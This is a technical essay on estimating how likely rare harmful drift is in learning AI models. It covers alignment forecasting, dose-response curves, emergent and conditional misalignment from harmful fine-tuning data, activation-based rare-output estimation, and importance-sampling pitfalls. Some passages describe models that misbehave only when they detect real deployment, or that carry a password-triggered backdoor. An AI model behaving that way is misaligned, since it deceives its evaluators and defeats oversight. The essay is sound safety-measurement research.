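In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict the effect of training before running it. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure, as measured by multiple-choice tests. Some datasets are ordinary training data in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are harmful. The forecaster learned from results on 12 weaker models and then had to predict results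 for five stronger models on datasets it hadn't seen.

Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly whether a failure would increase. The best method had an AI auditor read the data and rate how consistently the data encouraged that failure and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how common the failure was in general and how prone the model being trained already was to it. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, this method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, which was about how often failures increased.

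In principle, we could use such forecasts to estimate the probability of harmful drift by averaging them over many random experience streams. But the forecasts would have to be extremely accurate for harmless streams. If the true probability is one in a million and the typical harmless stream is given a 0.1% chance of harm, the estimate will be about a thousand times too high. We can't check whether a forecast of one in a million is right using a benchmark in which 22% of cases go wrong.

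The auditor also has no finished dataset to read, because a learning model's behaviour affects what it encounters next. Chen and colleagues tested only fixed datasets of 1,000 examples. Their forecaster might be more useful for choosing which experiences to make more common in importance sampling, where even a rough guess can help.

### Extending a dose-response curve

The most direct way to extrapolate for a continually learning model would be a dose-response experiment. Engineers would raise the share of harmful experiences, the learning rate or the number of updates until drift became common, record the fraction of runs that drift at each setting, and extend the curve to normal conditions. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for the probability of drift, but the toy learner shows how this extrapolation can succeed or fail.

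The toy learner normally gives each new input a weight of 0.1, and the probability that a run is harmful is 8.4 × 10⁻⁸. Raising the weight to 0.2 without changing the rest of the rule makes 0.45% of runs harmful, and raising it to 0.3 makes 4.1% harmful. About 25,000 runs would measure both percentages to within 10%. If we plot the logarithms of the two measured probabilities against the weight and extend the line to 0.1, we get 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly 6,000 times too high. If we plot them against 1/weight² instead, we get 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, about a third of the true value.

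The second plot works because the tail of a bell curve falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations. Here z is inversely proportional to the weight, which we know only because we wrote the learner's rule ourselves. For a language model, both plots would look equally reasonable, since two points fit a straight line on either one.

Extrapolating to more updates requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk per update is constant, a one in 10,000 chance of drift over 100 updates becomes about 1% over 10,000 updates. That would be an overestimate in the bandit problem, where most of the risk comes at the start. It could be a large underestimate for a model whose memory slowly fills with bad lessons, because the early updates would be nearly harmless.

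Extrapolating from a line that fits perfectly can still give a wrong estimate if harmful drift has a second cause. Suppose one kind of drift requires three harmful experiences to coincide, so its probability is 100d³ when a share d of all experiences is harmful. Suppose also that 2 runs in 100,000 drift for a reason unrelated to harmful experiences.

| Share of harmful experiences | Drift by the first route | Drift by the second route | Total |
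|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.002% | 10.002% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 0.002% | 1.252% |
| 2% | 0.08% | 0.002% | 0.082% |
| 0.1% (normal use) | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 0.00201% |

On logarithmic axes, the first three totals lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending that line to normal use gives a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly 190 times too low. The only sign of this error in the data is that drift at the 2% dose is 2.5% more common than it would be through the first route alone. Detecting that difference would take about 8 million runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo under normal conditions would need only 5 million to measure the true probability to within 10%.

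### Thresholds and curves that turn back

Experiments on harmful training data give reasons to doubt that real curves are smooth. Researchers fine-tune a few models at each dose and measure how often those models give harmful answers. The results show how behaviour responds to the mix of data, but not what share of runs drift.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. Extending a trend line from above such a threshold to below it overestimates the rate of misalignment, which is safer than underestimating it. A line fitted to short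 runs underestimates the rate in longer deployments if the model crosses the threshold partway through.

A behaviour can also become less common as the share of training data that causes it rises. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a model instructed to answer in German generate lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 30,000 lists, varying how many were ordinary ones written for other users. The new model answered Michael in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, but never when all of them did. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the name by contrast with the ordinary lists.

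They found the same pattern with a harmful trait. Training only on examples of cheating, under a prompt that permitted it, left the rate of misaligned answers at 6.7%. Replacing most of those examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7% under the same prompt. An engineer who tested only the highest dose of cheating examples, assuming it was the worst case, would have found almost no effect and predicted none at lower doses. This is a serious problem for dose-response curves because real experience streams are nearly always mixtures.

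The shape of the curve also depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data, the rate was already 22.3% with 20% insecure code and rose only to 25.0% with 90%. On some questions, the rate peaked at a middle share of insecure code and then fell. They confirmed that this wasn't noise by training six models at each of three key shares.

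## Estimating from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling and splitting can give an estimate above zero only if the simulation produces at least one failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, points out that some failures may be too hard for any search to find, in which case these methods would estimate their probability as zero. ARC instead proposes studying how the model computes its outputs and using that to estimate how often a failure should occur.

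ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses the hash function SHA-256 to show that a failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when we can't find an example of it. SHA-256 turns any text into 256 scrambled bits. Suppose a model outputs the hash of its prompt, and a failure means producing one particular string of bits. The only known way to find a prompt that causes the failure is to try about 2²⁵⁶ prompts, which is impossible. But the outputs look like random bits, so any given string should appear with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

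Importance sampling can't help here, because nobody knows how to change the distribution of prompts so that the string appears more often. Splitting can't help either, because changing one letter of a prompt scrambles the whole output. A prompt that gets 200 of the bits right is therefore no better a starting point than any other.

ARC worries most about a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves only when it sees signs that it is in real use. That model might react to a clue that testers can't produce, such as news of an event that hasn't happened yet. Most failures of language models are probably much easier to find.

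### A benchmark for rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares searching for failures with estimating from activations. It uses three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the highest logit, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a given target token.

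The prompts came from eight sources, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. Tokens at different positions were independent, so the exact probability of any prompt was easy to calculate. For each source and model, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion prompts (2³²). Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls (2¹⁶). With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would miss a token of probability 10⁻⁷ more than 99% of the time.

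Two of the methods use importance sampling on prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes each position of the prompt separately. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the output, to estimate how much each possible token x at position i would raise the target's logit. If sᵢ(x) is the average of these estimates, the proposal gives x a probability proportional to

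pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ(x) is its original probability and T controls the strength of the change. This is exponential tilting applied to tokens. It works badly when tokens matter only in combination, for example if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts the distribution over whole prompts by the target's actual logit, so it can account for combinations of tokens. Like Dorman and colleagues, it samples with a Markov chain, but each step replaces a single token, using gradients to find good replacements.

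The other approach, which ARC calls activation extrapolation, runs ordinary prompts through the model, fits a distribution to its internal activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each prompt. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the chance of a gap of zero or below.

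Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model converts them into logits:

1. Run n random prompts and save the list of activations from each.
2. Find the smallest change to typical activations that would make the target win, measured relative to how much the activations normally vary.
3. Split each list into a part a in the direction of that change and a remainder b, chosen so that a and b are uncorrelated.
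4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts, to make n² artificial lists.
5. Report the share of artificial lists that would make the model output the target.

QLD forms 4.3 billion combinations from 65,000 prompts and uses a sorting trick to avoid checking them one at a time. It can therefore estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ without finding any prompt that produces the target.

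Step 4 is the weak point because it treats a and b as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Suppose the target wins only when both are unusually large, and each is unusually large for one prompt in a thousand. If a and b were independent, the target would win for one prompt in a million. The true rate could be close to one in a thousand if the same prompts make both large, or zero if no prompt does.

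### The original result

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability/estimate.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9, so underestimating gives a much higher loss than overestimating by the same factor.

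The importance-sampling methods sometimes failed to find the target and so returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities, separately for each method and prompt source, and tested the fit on held-out tokens.

After this adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference barely beat giving every token the same, optimally chosen probability, which is roughly what plain Monte Carlo does after the adjustment. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC suggests that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

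MHIS is slow because every proposed replacement requires a full forward and backward pass through the model. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick test that discards poor replacements first. This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, however, both versions gave estimates far from the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that, within 65,000 calls, the chain rarely reached prompts that produced the targets. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this gives some support to ARC's doubts about search, although more calls might have been enough.

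A single token is also an unrealistic failure, as ARC acknowledges, since a filter could block it. Harm is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions. ARC suggests letting a second model turn such behaviour into a single token. For example, to estimate how often a model writes buggy code, GPT-4 could read the code, look for bugs and end its answer with YES if it found any. An activation method would then have to handle both models and all the text that passes between them.

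### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu replaced QLD's recombination with adaptive splitting, applied to activations instead of runs. They first fit a distribution to activations from about 65,000 ordinary prompts. The progress score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero.

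The algorithm works with 2,000 lists of activations. In each round, it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves every copy at random for 900 steps. The moves follow the fitted distribution, and the algorithm rejects any that would take a copy's score below the current threshold. At 40% per round, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

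Splitting does not require a prompt that produces the target, but it estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the real distribution. Some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any prompt.

The fit matters most in the tails, where ordinary prompts provide little information. Parulekar and Liu compared different fits on twelve targets with hexadecimal prompts. When they fitted a bell curve to each activation, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 50% with somewhat heavier tails, 8% with the tails used in their main tests, and zero with even heavier ones. The choice mattered much less for two other prompt sources. So, like extending a line beyond the data, this method can depend heavily on an assumption that ordinary samples barely test.

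### The winner depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu also objected to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. It turns every zero into b, a sensible guess for a token that the search couldn't find, but choosing b requires true probabilities that nobody would have in real use. They dropped the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite at zero. For every value t between the estimate and the true probability, it takes the distance from t to the truth, multiplies it by

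(t + ε)^(−α),

and adds up the results. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive relative to overestimates, and the small number ε limits the cost of a zero. A final rescaling makes the same relative error cost about the same at every probability.

With α = 2 and no ε, this is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5 and no ε, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction costs

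2√m + 2/√m − 4,

which is 3.0 for a factor of ten and 59 for a factor of 1,000. The table shows the average losses over the eight prompt sources, where lower is better. Parulekar and Liu had also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5): 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates cost more (α = 2): 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225; 443; 707 | 84,000; 338,000; 538,000 |
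| MHIS | 456; 453; 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |
| QLD | 67; 54; 47 | 7.9; 2,017; 857 |
| Splitting of activations | 17; 51; 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, both activation methods beat both importance-sampling methods on average, which reverses the original result. Much of the gap comes from the loss assigned to estimates of zero, which depends on ε. With the values used in these tests, estimating zero for a token of probability 10⁻⁵ gives a loss of about 3,400 when α is 1.5 and 30 million when α is 2. The size of the importance-sampling losses therefore means little, and the more useful result is that the searches often found nothing.

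Splitting performs better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though only slightly better on the two-layer model. QLD performs much better than splitting when underestimates are penalized more heavily, which favors its tendency to overestimate. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss with α = 2 was between 3.8 and 6.2 for seven of the eight prompt sources, which is what consistent overestimates by a factor of between 120 and 1,300 would produce.

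Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might prefer a method that overestimates. But an estimate that is hundreds of times too high could easily make a safe model look unacceptable. A cautious team could instead multiply the splitting estimates by a safety factor if the errors in those estimates were fairly uniform, but they aren't. In repeated tests, the standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and prompt source, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

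For the rarest tokens, the new loss also gives the odd result that QLD does worse than a method that always answers zero. For tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times among the 4.3 billion reference prompts, QLD's average loss under equal penalties was between 95 and 139, depending on the model. Always answering zero would give a loss between about 33 and 69 with the same ε, because ε keeps the penalty for a zero small when the true probability is tiny. Splitting did better than either, with a loss of about 18.

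The true probabilities in this range are also uncertain. A token of probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in the reference sample, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model under equal penalties. Splitting's advantage is largest for very rare tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models, and it was also 300 to 400 times faster.

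### Calculating the distribution from the weights

QLD and splitting both use ordinary prompts to estimate the distribution of activations. ARC's more ambitious aim is to calculate this distribution from the model's weights, without running any samples. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

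One method summarises the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates the effect of multiplying by the weights exactly, then approximates the effect of the activation function with a short series of polynomials. Repeating this layer by layer gives an estimate of the network's average output.

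For sufficiently wide networks and small target errors, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of this method takes about n times less computation than plain Monte Carlo, where n is the number of activations in each layer. In experiments with n = 256, the method took around 1,000 times less computation for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less for those with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

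They then estimated the probability of a rare event, a value in the last hidden layer exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo would need about six million samples for that accuracy. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

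ARC would also like to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training can't discourage a failure that never occurs in the training samples. With a good formula for the probability of the failure, developers could adjust the weights to lower that probability directly. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version of this training, without rare events, by teaching one small network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

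The guarantees apply only to random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. Separating the two would probably require a record of how training produced the weights.

That requirement is also part of a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which Eric Neyman and colleagues at ARC proposed in 2025. Wu and colleagues, who call the conjecture bold, describe it as the claim that reasoning about a network's mechanisms can estimate its behaviour at least as well as any other method, provided we know how training or some other process selected its weights. The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without making them play.

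A variation on the hash example shows why the selection process matters. Suppose someone takes a prompt from a list of a million, computes its hash, and asks how often a random prompt from the list gives that output. The answer is one in a million, but treating the hash as random would give practically zero. Similarly, if someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave on one password, an estimate that treats the model's weights as random would miss the password.

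The evidence for the principle is still limited. Even for random MLPs, nobody knows whether such a method can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate has to be very precise.

### Carrying the distribution through updates

All these results are for fixed networks, so at best they estimate q(s), the failure rate in one state. Estimating the probability of harmful drift this way would require carrying a distribution through every update as well as every layer.

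For the toy learner, this is easy. Its average stays at 0, and each update changes the variance of θ by the rule

new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 0.01.

Repeating this 100 times gives the variance found earlier, and so the probability of 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, without simulating a run.

The calculation is exact because the update rule is linear and the experiences follow a normal distribution. Other experiences with the same mean and variance can give completely different answers:

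| Experience at each step | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 0 |
| Usually 0, but +100 or −100 once in 10,000 steps | About 10⁻³ |

In the second case, θ can never exceed 1. In the third, a single +100 in the last 21 steps is enough to cause harm. A method that tracked only averages and variances would give 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ in every case. Higher cumulants would show that the distributions differ, but a few of them wouldn't determine the probability of an extreme result.

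Even the variances and covariances can't be computed for a language model without drastic simplification, because a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 × 10¹⁹ variances and covariances. The weights also affect which experiences come next, so the calculation would have to include users' responses, but the method of Wu and colleagues needs an exact formula for the inputs. If the model learns through stored notes instead, its weights stay fixed, but there is no obvious way to summarise a distribution over notes by averages and covariances. No published method seems to carry a distribution of activations through the updates of a learning language model.

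A more realistic use would be to combine activation estimates with splitting of whole runs. QLD could estimate how likely each saved model is to produce a forbidden token, even if none has produced it, and the simulation could copy the runs in which that estimate was rising. The estimate would be part of the progress score, so its tendency to be too high wouldn't bias the final probability. It would be useful only if a rising chance of that token meant the model was getting closer to harm.

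## Whether importance weights stay usable over long sequences

The main technical objection to importance sampling is that the weight of a run is a product, with one ratio for every experience whose probability the simulation changes. Small variations in these ratios compound. Suppose the ratios are independent and the average square of each one is 1.05. After 1,000 experiences, the average square of the weight is

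1.05¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹.

When experiences are normally distributed, moving every mean by 0.22 standard deviations is enough to shrink a typical weight to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The weights still average 1, but only because of a few enormous weights that a simulation of realistic size will almost never produce.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave the problem its name. The paper studies off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that, under fairly standard conditions, the variance of the ordinary importance-sampling estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

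Importance weights can become unusable over long sequences because the mismatch between the actual proposal and the ideal one compounds. Length alone doesn't cause this. Even with a ratio for every experience, the ideal proposal gives every harmful run the same weight.

### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of runs needed is roughly

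e^D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution to the proposal. With many fewer runs, the estimate will probably be too low. The rule is reliable when the logarithm of the weight varies little, compared with D, among the harmful runs that the true distribution would produce.

D is the sum of contributions from the individual experiences, so they share any limit on its size. With 10,000 runs, D can be as large as about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. If that total is spread evenly over 1,000 normally distributed experiences, each mean can be about 0.14 standard deviations from its ideal value. If the proposal alters half a million tokens, each can contribute only about 0.00002. An experience that has no effect on harm contributes nothing, as long as the proposal doesn't alter it.

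### Tilting every experience equally

The good proposal for the toy learner tilts recent experiences most and needs about 600 runs for a relative error of 10%. Someone who didn't know how the learner forgets might instead raise the mean of all 100 experiences by 1.2. The final θ would then average 1.2, so half the runs would end in harm, as with the good proposal.

If S is the sum of the experiences, the weight is now

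w = e^(72 − 1.2S).

Under this proposal S averages 120, so a typical weight is e⁻⁷², or about 5 × 10⁻³². Completing the square as before gives

p × w̄ = e¹⁴⁴ × N(10.46) ≈ 2.2 × 10³⁷.

Dividing by p² gives a relative variance of about 3 × 10⁵¹ for a single run, so reaching a relative error of 10% would take 3 × 10⁵³ runs. The true value is 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, but a thousand runs would typically give an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻²², and a million runs about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

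Most of the increase in relative variance comes from tilting experiences that have little effect on the final θ. Tilting the first 50 experiences raises the average final θ by only 0.006 but multiplies the relative variance by about 10³¹.

| Change to the experiences | Share of runs that are harmful | Relative variance of one run | Runs needed by the e^D rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 in 12 million | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
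| Recent ones raised most | 50% | 5.95 | 5 |
| All raised by 0.13 | 1 in 640,000 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| All raised by 1.2 | 50% | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10²⁶ |

The last two columns are far apart in the bottom row because a few extremely large, improbable weights dominate the variance. By both measures, this proposal is much worse than plain Monte Carlo.

A smaller shift doesn't help much. Among equal shifts, 0.13 gives the lowest variance, but it still needs 256 million runs for a relative error of 10%. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that separates the effect of tilting by the wrong amount from the effect of tilting in the wrong direction. For the toy learner, spreading the tilt equally adds at least 11.9 to D whatever the size of the shift, which multiplies the number of runs needed by about 140,000.

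### Remedies from reinforcement learning

Off-policy evaluation has two standard ways to shorten the product. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later decisions can't affect it. Stationary importance sampling replaces the product with a single ratio of how often the two policies visit a given state.

Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate the second method with an agent moving around a circle of states. One policy usually moves the agent clockwise, and the other moves it anticlockwise with the same probability. The variance of the weights for whole histories grows exponentially with their length, but both policies visit every state equally often, so the ratio of their visit frequencies is exactly 1 for each state.

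Neither per-decision weights nor stationary weights always reduce the variance. In a two-step example from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, the variance is 0.23 with ordinary weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with stationary weights, even though the stationary ratios are exact. This can happen because the total reward is a sum over steps, and changing the weights can make the terms of that sum more strongly correlated. Over long histories, the stationary method has a large advantage because its variance grows at most with the square of the length if the ratios are bounded.

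The per-decision idea carries over well to harmful drift. Each run can have only one first entry into the unsafe set, so there is no sum over steps whose terms could be correlated. The simulation can stop updating the importance weight at that entry, which never increases the variance. But this reduces the variance only a little if harm usually comes late, and not at all if safety is tested only at the end.

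State weights would completely fix the problem with the bad proposal for the toy learner. Raising every experience by 1.2 gives the final θ almost exactly the same distribution as the good proposal does, so the ratio for the final state is again e^(13.68 − 22.8θ), and about 600 runs are enough. But we can write down this ratio only because we know the true distribution of θ, which also lets us calculate p directly.

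For a network with billions of weights, practically no two runs would reach the same state, so someone would have to learn the ratio from simulations. The learned ratio would need to be most accurate for harmful states, which almost never occur under the true distribution. The method of Liu, Tang and colleagues also assumes that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern, which a model that keeps learning may never do.

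In principle, a simple summary such as the final safety score can replace the full state when averaging the weights, if the score alone decides whether the run was harmful. However, the average weight at each score has to be estimated from the same few runs. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that one version of this method, which predicts the weight from the reward by linear regression, gives the same result as the ordinary estimate.

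Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, drop the ratios for states where the choice of action makes little difference. This introduces some bias, but the variance then grows exponentially only with the number of steps that remain in the product. Dropping the first 50 ratios from the bad proposal would lower the estimate's relative variance to about 3 × 10²⁰ and make the estimate 16% too high on average.

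Bossens and Thomas need this approximation because their data come from decisions already made. A team running a simulation can leave those experiences untilted, which makes their ratios exactly 1 and causes no bias. If we apply the good proposal's tilt only to the toy learner's last 20 experiences, we need about 950 runs to reach a relative error of 10%. We would need the same number if each run had 100,000 experiences.

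This method is probably the best way to handle the curse of horizon for a model whose state is a set of network weights, because it requires no ratio between states. But it requires knowing which experiences are decisive. These are the last ones in the toy learner and the first ones in the bandit problem, but nobody knows which ones are decisive for a language model.

### Harm by a route the proposal misses

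In the two-sided version of the toy learner, where a final θ below −1.2 also counts as harm, a proposal that tilts only upwards nearly always gives an estimate of about half the true probability. With 10,000 runs, the apparent relative error would be only 2.4%, so the wrong estimate would look reliable.

A run from this proposal ends below −1.2 with probability 6.5 × 10⁻²⁶. The true relative variance is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, but the simulation would not reveal it.

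The e^D rule is also misleading here. It gives about 5 × 10¹² runs because D averages the logarithms of the weights over two very different groups of harmful runs. Beh and colleagues prove an exact condition that avoids this problem. The number of runs must be much larger than w/p, where w is a run's weight and p is the total probability of harm, for nearly every harmful run that the true distribution would produce. For the runs that end below −1.2, this ratio is typically about 10²⁵.

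In *Counterexamples in Importance Sampling for Large Deviations Probabilities* (1997), Glasserman and Wang followed the standard advice to build the proposal around the most likely way for a rare event to happen. They found cases where the variance was higher than that of plain Monte Carlo, or even infinite. In these cases the event could happen in more than one way, and the failure could occur even when the neglected way was less likely than the one used to build the proposal.

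If we move the toy learner's lower threshold to −1.5, the lower route accounts for only one in 2,700 harmful runs, so an estimate that misses it is 0.04% too low. The relative variance is still about 10²⁵. A huge variance can therefore occur with a very good estimate or a badly wrong one, depending on how much of the probability of harm comes from the missed route.

Beh and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch between variance and typical error. The cross-entropy method can fit the spread of a normal proposal as well as its mean. When harm lies beyond a single threshold, as in the original toy learner, the best-fitting proposal is much narrower than the true distribution. With this proposal, the number of runs needed for a reasonable estimate doesn't grow as harm gets rarer, but the estimate's variance is infinite once harm is rare enough. Keeping the original spread, as the good proposal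 does, avoids the infinite variance.

In practice, the proposal is rarely the best one available. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies how estimates behave in that case.

### What the usual checks can detect

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the standard formula always gives a value between 1 and the number of samples, so it can't detect an infinite variance. The formula also doesn't depend on the event whose probability is being estimated. If the proposal is the true distribution, all weights equal 1 and the formula gives its maximum value, even if the event is so rare that it never appears in the sample.

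Elvira and colleagues suggest including the event in the calculation, which for a probability means counting only the weights of harmful runs. This would detect the problem with the equal shift of 1.2, where a single run would usually hold more than half the total weight. It wouldn't detect the missing route. With 10,000 upward-tilted runs, the effective sample size is about 1,440 whether or not a final θ below −1.2 counts as harm, because the simulation produces the same runs in both cases. As Yang and colleagues warned, the formula can't account for a weight that isn't in the sample. A version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in Sanz-Alonso (2016), *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, also uses only the sampled weights.

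The estimated variance can also be small when the estimate is still far off. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a number of samples, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. A hard enough problem needs far more samples than that. The number in their proof is astronomically large, but the weakness also appears in practice. In one of their examples, each sample was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, while the actual error was large.

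Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest one, and considering the sample big enough if that share averages below about 1%. The equal shift of 1.2 would also fail this check if it were applied to harmful runs. In the two-sided problem, however, the largest share would be about 0.1%, so the estimate would pass. They give a similar counterexample themselves, in which half of the true probability lies on one point that the proposal rarely draws.

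Another check is whether the weights of all runs, harmful or not, average about 1. With 10,000 upward-tilted runs, the average would typically be around 0.1, because the simulation has missed most of the true distribution. But the average is just as low when only a high θ is harmful and the estimate is accurate, so a low average doesn't show whether the missed runs are harmful.

### Mixtures and splitting

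If the routes to harm are known, the remedy is to mix proposals. For the toy learner, tilting half of the runs upwards and half downwards, and calculating every weight from the whole mixture, gives a relative error of 10% with about 600 runs, as in the one-sided problem.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated the probability that an electricity company would run out of oil during a three-month winter. Bad conditions in any one month or any combination of months could cause a shortage, so he used seven tilted distributions, one for each possibility. Mixing these with untilted runs was about 55 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, compared with 12 times for a single tilt mixed with untilted runs.

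The number of combinations doubles with each period. Twenty periods give more than a million, so a long run needs some way to choose among them.

Hesterberg also recommends protecting every proposal by drawing a share λ of the runs from the true distribution, which he calls a defensive mixture. The weight becomes

w = P(run)/(λP(run) + (1 − λ)Q(run)),

which can't exceed 1/λ. With λ = 10%, no weight is above 10, and the variance is at most ten times that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. The mixture has to be over whole runs, because mixing separately at each experience would limit only the single ratios and not their product, as with the token-by-token mixture that Angell and colleagues used.

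A defensive mixture would reduce the relative variance of the equal shift from 3 × 10⁵¹ to at most 1.2 × 10⁸, and that of the two-sided problem from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10⁷, but it wouldn't make a typical estimate much better. Of 10,000 runs, 1,000 would be untilted, and the chance that any of those ended below −1.2 would be about 1 in 12,000. If one did, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 0.001, which would be far too high but would reveal the missing route. Otherwise, the estimate would still be half the true value.

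The tilt can also depend on the current state, for example upwards when θ is positive and downwards when it is negative. *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling* (Dupuis and Wang, 2005) uses an equation from game theory to construct and analyse such proposals. The method requires a written description of how the state moves, which is a serious limitation for a language model.

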